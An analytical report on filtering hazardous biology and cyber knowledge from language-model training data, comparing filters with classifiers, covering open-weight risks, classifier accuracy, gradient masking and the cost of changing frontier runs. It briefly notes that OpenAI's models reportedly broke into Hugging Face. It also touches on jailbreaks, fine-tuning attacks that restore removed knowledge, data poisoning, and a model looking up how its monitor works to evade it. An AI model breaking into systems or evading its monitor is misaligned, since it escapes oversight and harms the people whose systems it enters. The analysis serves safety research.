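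Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, while two older Claude models each beat them on 18, even though Opus 4 did better than its predecessors on many other biology tests. A filter could produce that pattern, but so could chance, since the difference is a single question and Anthropic regards the grading as unreliable.

Whether or not Anthropic filtered the data, the episode shows how much a filter would have to achieve. The company did rule out the danger for a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, whose users scored 42% in the same trial. For Opus 4 to have helped people no more than Sonnet 4 did, a filter would have had to remove a little over half of its advantage over the internet group:

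(63 − 42) / (63 − 25) = 21 / 38 ≈ 55%

The figure is rough because the groups were small and the margins wide, but it helps explain why a company with a threshold policy might see little value in a partial reduction. If a filter removes a third of a model's dangerous ability and the model still can't be cleared, the developer has to build the classifiers anyway, and its policy would have accepted those alone. The filter may still prevent some harm, but it doesn't save the developer any work.

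### When a model can look things up

Although *Deep Ignorance* is on the other side of the debate, its results support Wei's point about tools. It reports that filtering kept its models from memorising the dangerous information, but that they could still use it when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if a search tool had fetched it. Those models were small, and a more capable one would presumably get more out of an unfamiliar paper.

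When Anthropic tested Opus 4, it gave the model search and research tools for the knowledge tests, and participants in the planning trial could use Claude's research mode. On some computational biology tasks, Anthropic noticed that models could score very highly either by searching the literature or by recalling what they had learned in pre-training. It treated this as a flaw in the tasks, which were meant to test original analysis, but it also shows that search can sometimes replace recall, and a data filter blocks only recall.

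The filter can still help, because an experimenter who pastes the right passage into a prompt has already done the hardest part of the search. In practice, the information has to be available, someone has to know that it is needed, and the model has to pick out the useful source from many poor ones and combine it with the rest of the plan. A novice often doesn't know what to ask for, and if the model can't point it out, some of the necessary steps may never come up.

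In the planning trial, people without Claude had the internet and still reached only 25%, so access to public information wasn't enough. Opus 4 added 38 points, but the trial doesn't show how many of these came from facts the model remembered and how many from its skill at finding, explaining and organising material. If most came from memory, a filter could remove much of the help even from a model with a search engine. If most came from general skill, Wei is right that filtering will matter less and less. Repeating the trial with a filtered model that can search would separate these two explanations far better than another multiple-choice test.

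Wei added that Anthropic had tried to filter "this kind of data" and hadn't gained enough assurance from it. He didn't say whether he meant the pages a model retrieves while working or training examples that teach it to do research. The difference matters because developers can change a filter on retrieved pages from one day to the next, as they can a classifier, whereas a model that had never learned to do research would be a much worse product.

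### Redundant or complementary?

Some people go further and argue that even a perfect filter, one that removed all dangerous knowledge and no harmless knowledge, would be redundant. The model could still look up the dangerous material, so the developer would need either a model that refuses to do so or a monitor that stops it. Any refusal or monitor good enough to prevent misuse of looked-up knowledge would also prevent misuse of knowledge learned in training.

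This is correct if the later safeguard never fails. To see what happens when it sometimes does, let c be the share of misuse attempts that get past the classifiers. Let r be the chance that a filtered model can then supply the missing knowledge anyway, because the filter overlooked it or the model found it elsewhere. If an unfiltered model could always supply it, then:

success rate without a filter = c

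success rate with a filter = c × r

The filter therefore stops a share c × (1 − r) of all attempts. If one attempt in ten gets past the classifiers (c = 0.1) and a filtered model can still help half the time (r = 0.5), the filter lowers the success rate from 10% to 5%. If only one attempt in a thousand gets through (c = 0.001), the same filter lowers the rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. The filter halves the remaining risk in both cases, but the second reduction is a hundred times smaller, while the disadvantage to biologists is the same. If r is close to one because the model has a good search tool, the filter stops almost no attempts, however often the classifiers fail.

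Anthropic doesn't claim that c is tiny. In its 2025 safeguards report, it expected a jailbreak that could extract detailed help across the whole subject to be publicly known on at most 10–20% of days, or 36 to 73 days a year. It added that jailbreaks usually make a model's answers worse, and that an attacker needs help for weeks or months, which a jailbreak lasting a few days wouldn't provide. Even so, on those days a filter would be one of the few obstacles left.

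A filter also covers some situations that classifiers don't. When Anthropic released Opus 4, its classifiers covered only biological weapons, while the filter that Chen and colleagues tested also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A thief who steals a model's parameters can run it without classifiers. Anthropic thinks most attackers are unlikely to manage such a theft, but its ASL-3 security measures aren't designed to stop the most capable state-backed groups. A filter would slow those groups less than it would slow an amateur, because a state can collect the missing papers and train the stolen model on them.

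Anthropic lets vetted scientists use its models without the classifiers because they need the dual-use knowledge. But filtering the training data would take that knowledge away from them, unless the developer also kept a second version of the model for such users, as O'Brien has suggested.

Data filtering and classifiers are therefore complementary, but a filter adds less as classifiers improve and as models get better at searching. Wei's arguments are stronger against a broad filter than a narrow one, because a broad filter would do lasting harm to science for a benefit that may shrink. If removing only the text most directly about weapons does little good but also little harm, a developer could reasonably do it anyway, and Anthropic's own policy calls for several layers of defence. The decision would then depend mostly on the cost and risk of changing the training run.

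### Biology, hacking and other subjects

How much filtering can achieve depends on how much of the removed text has legitimate uses and how easily a model can recover the knowledge by other means. Biology is difficult to filter because the dangerous papers and the useful ones overlap so much. But missing facts can remain an obstacle there, because a model can't check a guess about a virus by reasoning alone. Someone has to find a published result or do the experiment.

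Cyber offence is probably a worse subject for filtering on both counts. To find and repair a flaw, a programmer has to understand how attackers exploit it, so the same explanations help attackers and defenders. Much of cyber offence is also ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code, noticing a mistake and writing a program that triggers it. Developers can't remove those skills without damaging some of the most valuable work their models do. According to Anthropic's risk report, its own staff use Opus 4.6 heavily for coding.

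A model can also recover knowledge of hacking more easily than knowledge of biology. It can run a program, try an attack, read the error message and try again within minutes, while a biologist may wait weeks for similar feedback. Post-training also rewards models for solving programming problems this way. A filter might still remove ready-made attack code or descriptions of particular weaknesses, which could hinder a small model or an unskilled user. But the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, and the *Deep Ignorance* team all concerned weapons or medicine, so they don't show that filtering would work for hacking.

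Researchers have found that knowledge removed from models trained on DNA and protein sequences returned easily, so filtering alone offers weaker protection for these models than for models trained on ordinary text.

The best subjects for filtering are those that few customers need. Wei made an exception for these, and wouldn't rule out removing text with little or no dual use, such as papers on AI control. AI control is the study of how to prevent harm from an AI system that may be working against its developers, for instance by having another model monitor it. A detailed description of the monitoring could teach such a system how to avoid it. Chen and colleagues similarly proposed filtering out research papers that describe how AI systems could deceive people or sabotage work.

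Removing these papers would make the model less helpful to AI safety researchers, but no less helpful to most users. The objection about tools is also weaker here. A person who wants help with a weapon can give the model a search engine and tell it what to look for. A model trying to evade its own monitor would have to look up how the monitor works while being monitored, and the search could reveal the attempt. This protection works only if the developer records the model's searches and a person or program reads the records.

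### Why open-weight models are different

Almost all the advantages of classifiers depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer can't quickly repair a classifier, watch for new jailbreaks or withdraw an exemption from a user who abuses it. EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance* makes this the main argument for filtering the training data of open-weight models. According to the summary, safeguards that only suppress knowledge could plausibly work only where users must go through an interface that the developer monitors.

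A footnote to Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, reproduced in the company's report on Opus 4, also supports this. It says that it might be difficult or impossible for a model to pass the required attack tests if its weights were released, because fine-tuning can easily remove the safeguards. When weights are released, c in the formula above is close to one, so the filter's contribution becomes roughly 1 − r. Better classifiers no longer reduce that contribution, because the user can turn them off.

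O'Brien made this distinction in his reply to Wei. He accepted that people can reasonably disagree about the loss to science in a closed model such as Claude, because it has other safeguards. For open-weight models, he argued, developers still need ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of the parameters, at least until someone finds post-training that users can't undo. OpenAI appears to have reached a similar conclusion. According to the model card for its open-weight model, as quoted by Fortune, the company filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity.

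The objection about tools still applies, however. People who run a model themselves can connect it to any search engine, give it whatever papers they have collected, fine-tune it and keep no records. Filtering an open-weight model's training data therefore protects mainly against people who lack the knowledge to assemble the missing material or the skill to train the model on it. That covers a large part of the group the ASL-3 threshold concerns, people with basic scientific training, but not a well-funded team with an experienced biologist.

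The gain in safety also depends on which other models are available to download. An attacker who finds that one model lacks knowledge of pathogens can try another of similar ability, so one developer's filtering reduces the total risk only a little if its competitors don't filter. This is also true of closed models to some extent, but an attacker has to defeat each company's safeguards separately. One capable, unfiltered open-weight model is enough for an attacker, and its developer can't recall it after release. A developer that filters alone therefore accepts the full loss of scientific knowledge in its model, while most of the safety benefit depends on other developers filtering too.

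## Can the unwanted material be found accurately and cheaply?

Developers of large models can usually search their training data for unwanted material using less than 1% of the compute that training takes. Finding the material accurately is harder, because dangerous text is so rare that even a good classifier removes much more harmless text than dangerous text. The classifier also misses some of the dangerous text, and researchers don't yet know how much a frontier model would learn from the text it misses.

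### Precision, recall and the threshold

A classifier gives each document a score, and the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of harmful text that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed text that is harmful. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless text that the filter removes. Lowering the threshold raises recall, but it usually lowers precision because more harmless documents score above it.

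Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens, of which 0.1% are harmful, and a classifier with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%:

harmful text removed = 0.9 × 10 billion = 9 billion tokens

harmful text left = 1 billion tokens

harmless text removed = 0.01 × 9,990 billion ≈ 100 billion tokens

precision = 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

This classifier labels about 99% of tokens correctly, but eleven of every twelve tokens it removes are harmless because the data contain 999 harmless tokens for each harmful one. If its false-positive rate were lowered to 0.1%, about 47% of the removed tokens would be harmful.

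A classifier's mistakes aren't spread evenly, so a filter that wrongly removes a small share of the data can still remove much of one subject. If it wrongly removed 100 billion tokens out of 10 trillion, a developer could replace them. But if biology made up 2% of the data and all the mistakes fell there, the filter would remove half of the biology.

A keyword blocklist's precision depends heavily on the share of documents that are on the target subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents in a test set with 44% precision, but more than a third of the test documents were on target. In the real web data, it flagged 8.42% of documents, and the second-stage classifier, at a threshold of 0.5, confirmed only 0.94% of all documents. If the classifier was right, only about one flagged document in nine was on target. The blocklist includes some very general terms,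 such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

Using that 0.5 threshold for mid-training too would have removed 2.02% of the documents. For the weak filter, the team instead chose 0.0105, which removed about 5%. It discarded many documents that the classifier scored as probably harmless so that it would miss fewer harmful ones.

A developer can estimate precision by reading a sample of what the filter removed. Recall is much harder to check. In the example above, only about one in 10,000 of the remaining tokens is harmful. If the same proportion holds for documents, someone would have to read about a million of them to find a hundred that the filter missed. Researchers instead measure recall on test documents whose labels they already know, but this estimate becomes less reliable the more those documents differ from the real data.

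### What a filter costs

Running a classifier takes about two operations per parameter for each token, while training takes about six. The extra cost is therefore:

filtering / training = (2 × classifier parameters × tokens scanned) / (6 × model parameters × tokens trained on)

Running a classifier with 1 billion parameters over the training text adds about 0.3% to the compute needed to train a model with 100 billion active parameters. Scanning a raw pool five times as large as the training text adds 1.7%. These percentages fall as models grow, but only if the classifier stays small. A classifier as large as the model itself would add a third to the training compute, even if it scanned only the training text.

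*Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering added 0.83% to training compute when both filtering stages covered all the data, and 0.61% with the weak filter. About two thirds of the larger figure came from using other language models to write and label examples for the classifier, and that work need not grow with the size of the model being trained. Running the classifier took only about 0.25% of training compute because the blocklist had already cleared more than 90% of the documents. Running it on every document would have taken about 1.4%.

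The filtering run occupied 80 processors for about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours. Training one model took about 15,600, so filtering used 18% as much processor time as training, rather than 0.83%. Part of the difference may arise because the keyword search runs on ordinary processors while the expensive ones sit idle. A developer with a better-organised pipeline could probably avoid most of this idle time, and can reuse the filtered data for several models.

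Rathi and Radford say only that their classifier uses a small fraction of pre-training compute. It has roughly 450 million parameters in all, so by the formula above, scanning the data took about 8% as much compute as training their largest model. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the figure would be about 0.15%.

Frontier developers can afford to filter their training data, but cost limits which classifier they can use. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate classifier they tested, was too expensive to run over the whole training set, so they used a model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

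### High scores on artificial documents

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting material about CBRN weapons. The cheapest searched for names associated with these weapons, and the next cheapest scored documents by their words and word pairs. One of the more elaborate methods flagged documents that a model trained on a lot of harmful text predicted much better than another model did. The two best methods relied on written rules about prohibited content. One gave Sonnet the rules in a prompt, and the other fine-tuned a small model on labelled examples.

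They compared the methods by F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Sonnet scored 0.96, and the small model scored 0.94 at a fraction of the cost. Adding Sonnet as a second stage to check the small model's decisions unexpectedly made the filter worse. Models trained on data from the two-stage filter scored slightly higher on the CBRN test than models trained on unfiltered data. The small model on its own gave the reduction of one third described earlier, so the team chose it.

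Chen and colleagues suspect that their test documents were too unlike real ones. They had no labelled documents, so they created harmful examples by having a version of Sonnet without refusal training answer questions from WMDP, and harmless ones by having Sonnet answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. Real training data includes papers, forum threads, tables and badly scanned books, many of which mention a dangerous subject only in passing.

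The test was probably also too easy. Sonnet was classifying documents it had written itself, and the two groups answered different sets of questions. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising the style or difficulty of the questions, without learning much about the borderline papers that make filtering hard. The team's other explanation is that the idea of harm may be too subtle to put in a prompt, while fine-tuning lets a model learn it from examples.

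Even a realistic test set can overstate precision if its share of harmful documents is higher than the training data's. If half of the test documents were harmful and the small model's precision and recall were both 0.94, its false-positive rate would be 6%. With the same error rates, its precision would fall to about 1.5% if only 0.1% of the training data were harmful. A developer can increase precision by raising the classification threshold, but this lowers recall.

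The team also read samples of the material the filter flagged and found that they matched what the team wanted to remove. This is good evidence about precision, but it doesn't show what the filter missed.

*Deep Ignorance* had real labelled documents, but nearly all were scientific papers. To make the training examples more varied, the team used one language model to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and another to label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. When the team added some of these web documents to the test set, the blocklist's precision fell from 58% to 44%. Neither team found a substitute for training a model on the filtered data and seeing what it had learned, which costs far more than testing a classifier.

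### Labelling single tokens

Filtering tokens requires a label for each token, and nobody has a large collection of text labelled that way. Rathi and Radford made their labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Their method had four steps:

1. A language model described each feature of an existing autoencoder, built for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and another decided which descriptions were medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600.
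2. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features unusually strongly.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of the features, and repeated this until nothing changed. In a phrase like "insert the catheter", this catches all three words instead of just the last.
4. They used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a much smaller classifier, since running Gemma over the whole training set would have cost too much.

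The small classifier combines two language models, one that reads forwards and one that reads backwards, because the words after "virus" may show whether the text is about medicine or computers. The researchers trained both models partly on medical papers. A pair with 61 million parameters per model reached an F1 of 0.877 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model more than three times the pair's combined size. The final, larger pair reached 0.894.

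The document classifier had a higher F1 score (0.941) than the token classifier but made a weaker filter, because so many documents are only partly medical. F1 is therefore a poor guide for choosing between filters that work on different units of text. Among token classifiers each set to remove 20% of tokens, the more accurate ones made better filters.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the comparison on models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, with results less favourable to token filtering. In the largest models, both filters removed about 20% of tokens. Measured by the loss on correct exam answers, token filtering did more than twice as much damage as the other filter to both medical knowledge and biology. With either filter, the loss rose about three times as much on medicine as on biology, so token filtering was stronger in this test but hardly more selective. This suggests that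 its advantage depends on the details of the setup, though it doesn't refute Rathi and Radford, who compared the two methods across a range of thresholds.

To test how labelling errors affect filtering, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, but adding more errors to an already bad classifier made little difference. Their best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder labels on 11% of tokens before they added any errors.

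Research has found that a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold until it catches nearly all the unwanted material. This also removes a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. However, the most heavily filtered models performed worse in every area.

Token classifiers also worked well when trained on rough labels. Those trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. When a tiny classifier labelled the training examples for a larger one, the larger one outperformed the tiny one at labelling tokens, but not at labelling documents.

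A frontier developer would have to work with worse labels than these. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they trained, and they point out that such a gap is harder to find as models grow. Random mistakes are also probably less harmful than systematic ones, since a filter that always misses one kind of document leaves all of those documents in the training data.

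### Absorbing what the filter misses

Selective gradient masking (SGTM) is a form of gradient routing designed for imperfect labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, introduced it as an alternative to finding every harmful document. It works as follows:

1. The developer reserves a small part of every layer of the network for the target subject. In the main experiment this was one of 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of 4,096 units in the rest of the layer.
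2. A classifier sorts the training text into three groups: text that is clearly on the target subject, text that clearly isn't, and everything else.
3. On target text, the whole network makes the prediction, but training changes only the reserved part. It does this by setting the gradients for all other parameters to zero.
4. On clearly harmless text, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
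5. On everything else, training proceeds normally and can change any parameter.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes what they had learned.

Harmful documents that the classifier missed end up in the "everything else" group, so training on them could change the whole network. But by then the reserved parameters already specialise in the documents' subject, so they contribute much of the prediction and receive most of the resulting changes. To check this, Shilov and colleagues measured the gradients without any masking and found that text on the target subject mainly changed the reserved parameters, while other text mainly changed the rest.

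They first tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. A data filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of them. After deletion, their model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, Spanish is unusually easy to isolate because it shares so few words with English.

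In a second, more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed biology articles and a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives the share of training compute that each method in effect wasted. A figure of 7% means an unfiltered model would have reached the same loss with 7% less compute, and a negative figure means it would have needed more.

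| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (to be removed) | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. The paper describes this as a better trade-off than filtering because, at any given level of retained knowledge during training, the SGTM model had less knowledge of biology. But developers release the finished model, and the one trained with the weak filter was much better at medicine and chemistry than SGTM's. For a company mainly worried about losing scientific knowledge, removing slightly more biology does not justify a 38% penalty in neighbouring subjects.

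The 5% penalty on general knowledge (6% elsewhere in the paper) is also several times the cost of running a classifier. The filters did better than no filtering on general knowledge because they replaced the biology with more general articles.

SGTM made the removed knowledge about as hard to restore as filtering did. An attacker needed to train the SGTM model on 92 million tokens of biology to bring it back to the unfiltered level, the same as for the strict filter and slightly more than the 85 million for the weak one. With the unlearning method RMU, the attacker needed only 13 million tokens.

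The case for SGTM is strongest when the classifier misses a lot. In the Spanish experiment, SGTM removed more than filtering did at almost every level of recall below 100%, with the largest advantage when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the target text. Shilov and colleagues partly justify the method by citing the 44% precision in *Deep Ignorance*, but that figure is for the blocklist alone, not the classifier applied after it. A developer with a better classifier has less reason to accept SGTM's penalty.

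Glarou and Jaggi compensate for an imperfect filter in another way. They filter the data, then take some of the most clearly medical documents they removed and use them once every 50 training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Compared with filtering alone, this meant an attacker needed 20 times as many tokens to restore the medical knowledge in their largest model, while the model's performance on biology was only slightly worse. The attack still took only about 2 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the model's training data.

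### Do larger models need fewer examples?

The U-shaped scaling that Rathi and Radford warn of could occur if large models can learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses. In the earlier example, a filter with 90% recall leaves a billion harmful tokens in the data, about three times as many as *Deep Ignorance* used in its fine-tuning attack. The missed tokens are less dangerous than this comparison suggests, because they are scattered among 10 trillion others, while an attacker concentrates the harmful text at the end of training.

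Shilov and colleagues support the worry with research by Souly and colleagues on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change how a model behaves. The number of planted documents needed stayed roughly constant as models grew, even though the larger models were trained on far more ordinary text. If dangerous knowledge works the same way, larger models need more accurate filters. But the analogy is imperfect because planted documents are written to teach one simple behaviour, while the knowledge needed for a weapon consists of many separate facts. The documents a filter misses may not contain all of them.

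Models can learn from fragmentary or garbled text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from sentences occasionally quoted in its English training pages. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large models trained for long enough benefit even from documents whose words are in random order. That study measured general ability, not dangerous knowledge, but it is a reason not to dismiss the documents a filter misses just because they are fragmentary or badly written.

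The worry also weakens the argument for setting a low threshold and relying on scale to recover the lost biology. If a large model can relearn biology from what an aggressive filter leaves in, it may also learn about weapons from the material the filter misses. The strategy works only if the filter leaves much more biology than weapons material, which is least likely where the two overlap.

The experiments on medicine, which went up to 1.8 billion parameters, suggest the opposite, and Roland and colleagues also conclude that filtering scales favourably. Those filters missed some text too, so the larger models could have learned from it, but they didn't catch up. This is fairly good evidence that missed documents don't ruin a filter at moderate model sizes. The models used to test different error rates directly were smaller still, at no more than 521 million parameters.

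Perfect recall might not be enough either. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image models trained without any of the images a filter had labelled unsafe still produced some unsafe pictures. Retraining on data filtered under stricter and different definitions of "safe" didn't eliminate the problem, so missed images don't seem to explain it. An image model can probably assemble an unsafe picture from harmless parts more easily than a language model can reconstruct biology that was removed from its training data, but for a subject like hacking, a better classifier might solve only part of the problem.

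## What does it cost to change a frontier training run, and what can go wrong?

Repeating a frontier pre-training run would probably cost between half a billion and a billion dollars in compute. The largest developers could pay that, but they have more to fear from falling months behind their rivals, or from selling slightly worse products for as long as they build on the same base model. Removing documents from the training data is unlikely to make a run break down, but it can damage the model in ways that routine checks don't catch.

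### The price of one run

One participant in the online discussion of Jerry Wei's statement put the cost of training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens at about $20,000. At six operations per parameter per token, that run takes

6 × 6 billion × 500 billion = 1.8 × 10²² FLOP

Developers of closed models rarely say how much compute a run takes, so any figure for a frontier run is an assumption. Suppose it takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 150 times as much as Beam's pre-training. Then

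(5 × 10²⁶) / (1.8 × 10²²) ≈ 28,000

28,000 × $20,000 ≈ $560 million

The forum estimate is plausible but somewhat low. Each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 15,600 processor-hours for 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that speed, the 6-billion-parameter model would take about 12,300 processor-hours, so a cost of $20,000 implies a price of roughly $1.60 per processor-hour. At $3 per processor-hour, training that model would cost $37,000 and the frontier run would cost about $1 billion.

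Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives another check on training costs. Moonshot trained the model, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* repeats a CNBC report that the training cost around $4.6 million. CNBC relied on one unnamed source, and it isn't clear what the figure includes.

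| Basis for the price | Cost per 10²⁴ FLOP | Cost of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Forum estimate | $1.1 million | $560 million |
| Kimi K2, from one unnamed source | $1.5 million | $770 million |
| *Deep Ignorance*'s speed, at $3 per processor-hour | $2.1 million | $1.0 billion |

All three rows are calculated as if an operation costs the same in a huge run as in a small one. It could cost more in a huge run, because tens of thousands of processors spend time waiting for one another and some fail, or less, because large developers buy newer hardware in bulk. The two rows based on small runs leave out salaries, earlier experiments and post-training.

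There seems to be no public estimate of the training cost of any closed model released in 2026. Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). That description is broad enough to fit every figure in the table.

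At the per-processor speed in *Deep Ignorance*, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take roughly 340 million processor-hours, or nearly five months on 100,000 processors.

### Compute, time, staff and revenue

A developer that changes a training run may have to repeat it, which would take more compute and time and could let rivals get ahead. Testing the change also takes staff and compute. If the change makes the base model worse, the products built on it may earn less.

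The worst case for compute is repeating the whole training run. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and can return to the last good one after a breakdown. Checkpoints don't help much with a faulty filter, because the filter affects the data from the first step. But if the filter removed too much, the developer may be able to train the finished model on the missing text, which O'Brien expects to work given enough data.

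If the filter removed too little, the mistake is harder to repair, but the model should be no more dangerous than one trained without a filter. The developer would need to restart training only if it had been relying on the filter, for example because it planned to release the model's parameters.

For a company as large as Anthropic, a wasted $560 million run would be a small share of computing spending. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and $560 million is about 6% of that. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the company as expecting to pay one supplier, SpaceXAI, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it has ordered is available. At that rate, $560 million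 would cover less than six days.

Anthropic has also committed to paying Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of $252 billion for computing "regardless of actual usage," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A company in this position might not pay more to repeat a training run, but it would have to take processors away from customers or from its next model.

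Time is probably more expensive. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second. Suppose growth continued at that rate and a six-week delay to a new model pushed all of it back by six weeks. A quarter has 13 weeks, so

1.45^(6/13) ≈ 1.19

1 − 1/1.19 ≈ 16%

Revenue in each later quarter would then be about 16% lower than without the delay. Even based on third-quarter revenue, that is about $2.7 billion, nearly five times the compute cost of the whole run. This estimate probably overstates the loss because existing models would keep attracting customers during the delay, but it leaves out customers who permanently switch to a rival.

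Testing a filter by training one filtered and one unfiltered model, each with 1% of the frontier run's compute, would cost about $11 million at the forum price. With 10% of the compute each, the pair would cost over $110 million. A developer would therefore save about $100 million if it could learn enough from the smaller test.

Staff costs are harder to estimate. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and only some of them work on pre-training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 people to safety work in November, after earlier moving dozens of technical employees, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and the teams that run its models. Their new projects cover alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. A data filter would compete with those projects for some of the same people.

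The largest cost could come from weaker products. Anthropic earns about $67 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. If a filter reduced that by 1%, the company would lose about $670 million a year until it replaced the base model. One year's loss would exceed the $560 million price of the run.

Customers seem to notice differences in quality. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed ahead for long. According to thezvi, Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because its models had become less useful in practice relative to competitors', though he also mentions a possible seasonal dip and customers' concerns about data retention.

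A biology filter wouldn't make a model worse at everything, however. O'Brien guesses that a model with limited dual-use knowledge would be good enough for more than 99% of users. If so, the direct loss of revenue might be small, but a pharmaceutical company may spend far more than the average user. Developers don't publish how much they earn from biology, so outsiders can't tell whether 1% is too high or too low an estimate of the lost revenue.

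### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic has already delayed pre-training a new frontier base model for the sake of safety, to better protect its parameters and other intellectual property against theft. It disclosed this in the risk section of its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026. The delay lasted more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

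The reason was security, not data filtering. Nothing in the reports suggests that a filter had failed or that Anthropic was building one to remove a capability. The episode still shows how much a company thinks it loses from a delay, whatever the reason.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay on 30 November that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the parameters and the quality of the model's alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. This is probably the delay that the prospectus disclosed, although the October reports describe that delay as having already happened.

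Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A developer that had to repeat a five-month run because of a fault could therefore lose its lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

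Mathur reports that, as part of this work, Anthropic is improving its pre-training data to make its models better aligned. This means the company is willing to alter its pre-training data for safety reasons while a very expensive training run is on hold, although the change isn't capability filtering.

The delay also weakens the argument that competition rules out any costly safety measure. thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did, but about a month later Anthropic announced the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors didn't obviously object, though a single day's price can move for many reasons. OpenAI had also paused some training earlier in the year, after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

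A company that accepts a six-week delay for security might accept some delay for a filter, but only if it expected a comparable benefit. Protecting the parameters reduces the risk from every dangerous capability in the model and protects the company's most valuable property. A filter for one subject reduces only one risk and has no commercial benefit.

A filter needn't delay training if the developer runs it while preparing the rest of the data. According to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay. The six-week delay would be a good time to test a filter because the main run is already on hold, although there is no report that Anthropic is doing so.

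### How large runs fail

Companies have little reason to publish their failures. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on Moonshot's model, describes a successful training run and explains a fault that could have spoiled it.

The fault can cause loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's prediction error. A small spike may disappear by itself, but the model may never recover from a large one, in which case the developer has to go back to a checkpoint and change something. Kimi K2's developers were using an optimiser (the procedure that turns each gradient into a change in the parameters) called Muon. Models learn more from each token with Muon than with the widely used AdamW. But in a test run of a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, some of the numbers inside the network grew far too large.

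Those numbers were attention scores, which determine how strongly a model relates one word to another. For each pair of words, the model multiplies a list of numbers called a query by another called a key:

score = (query · key) / √d

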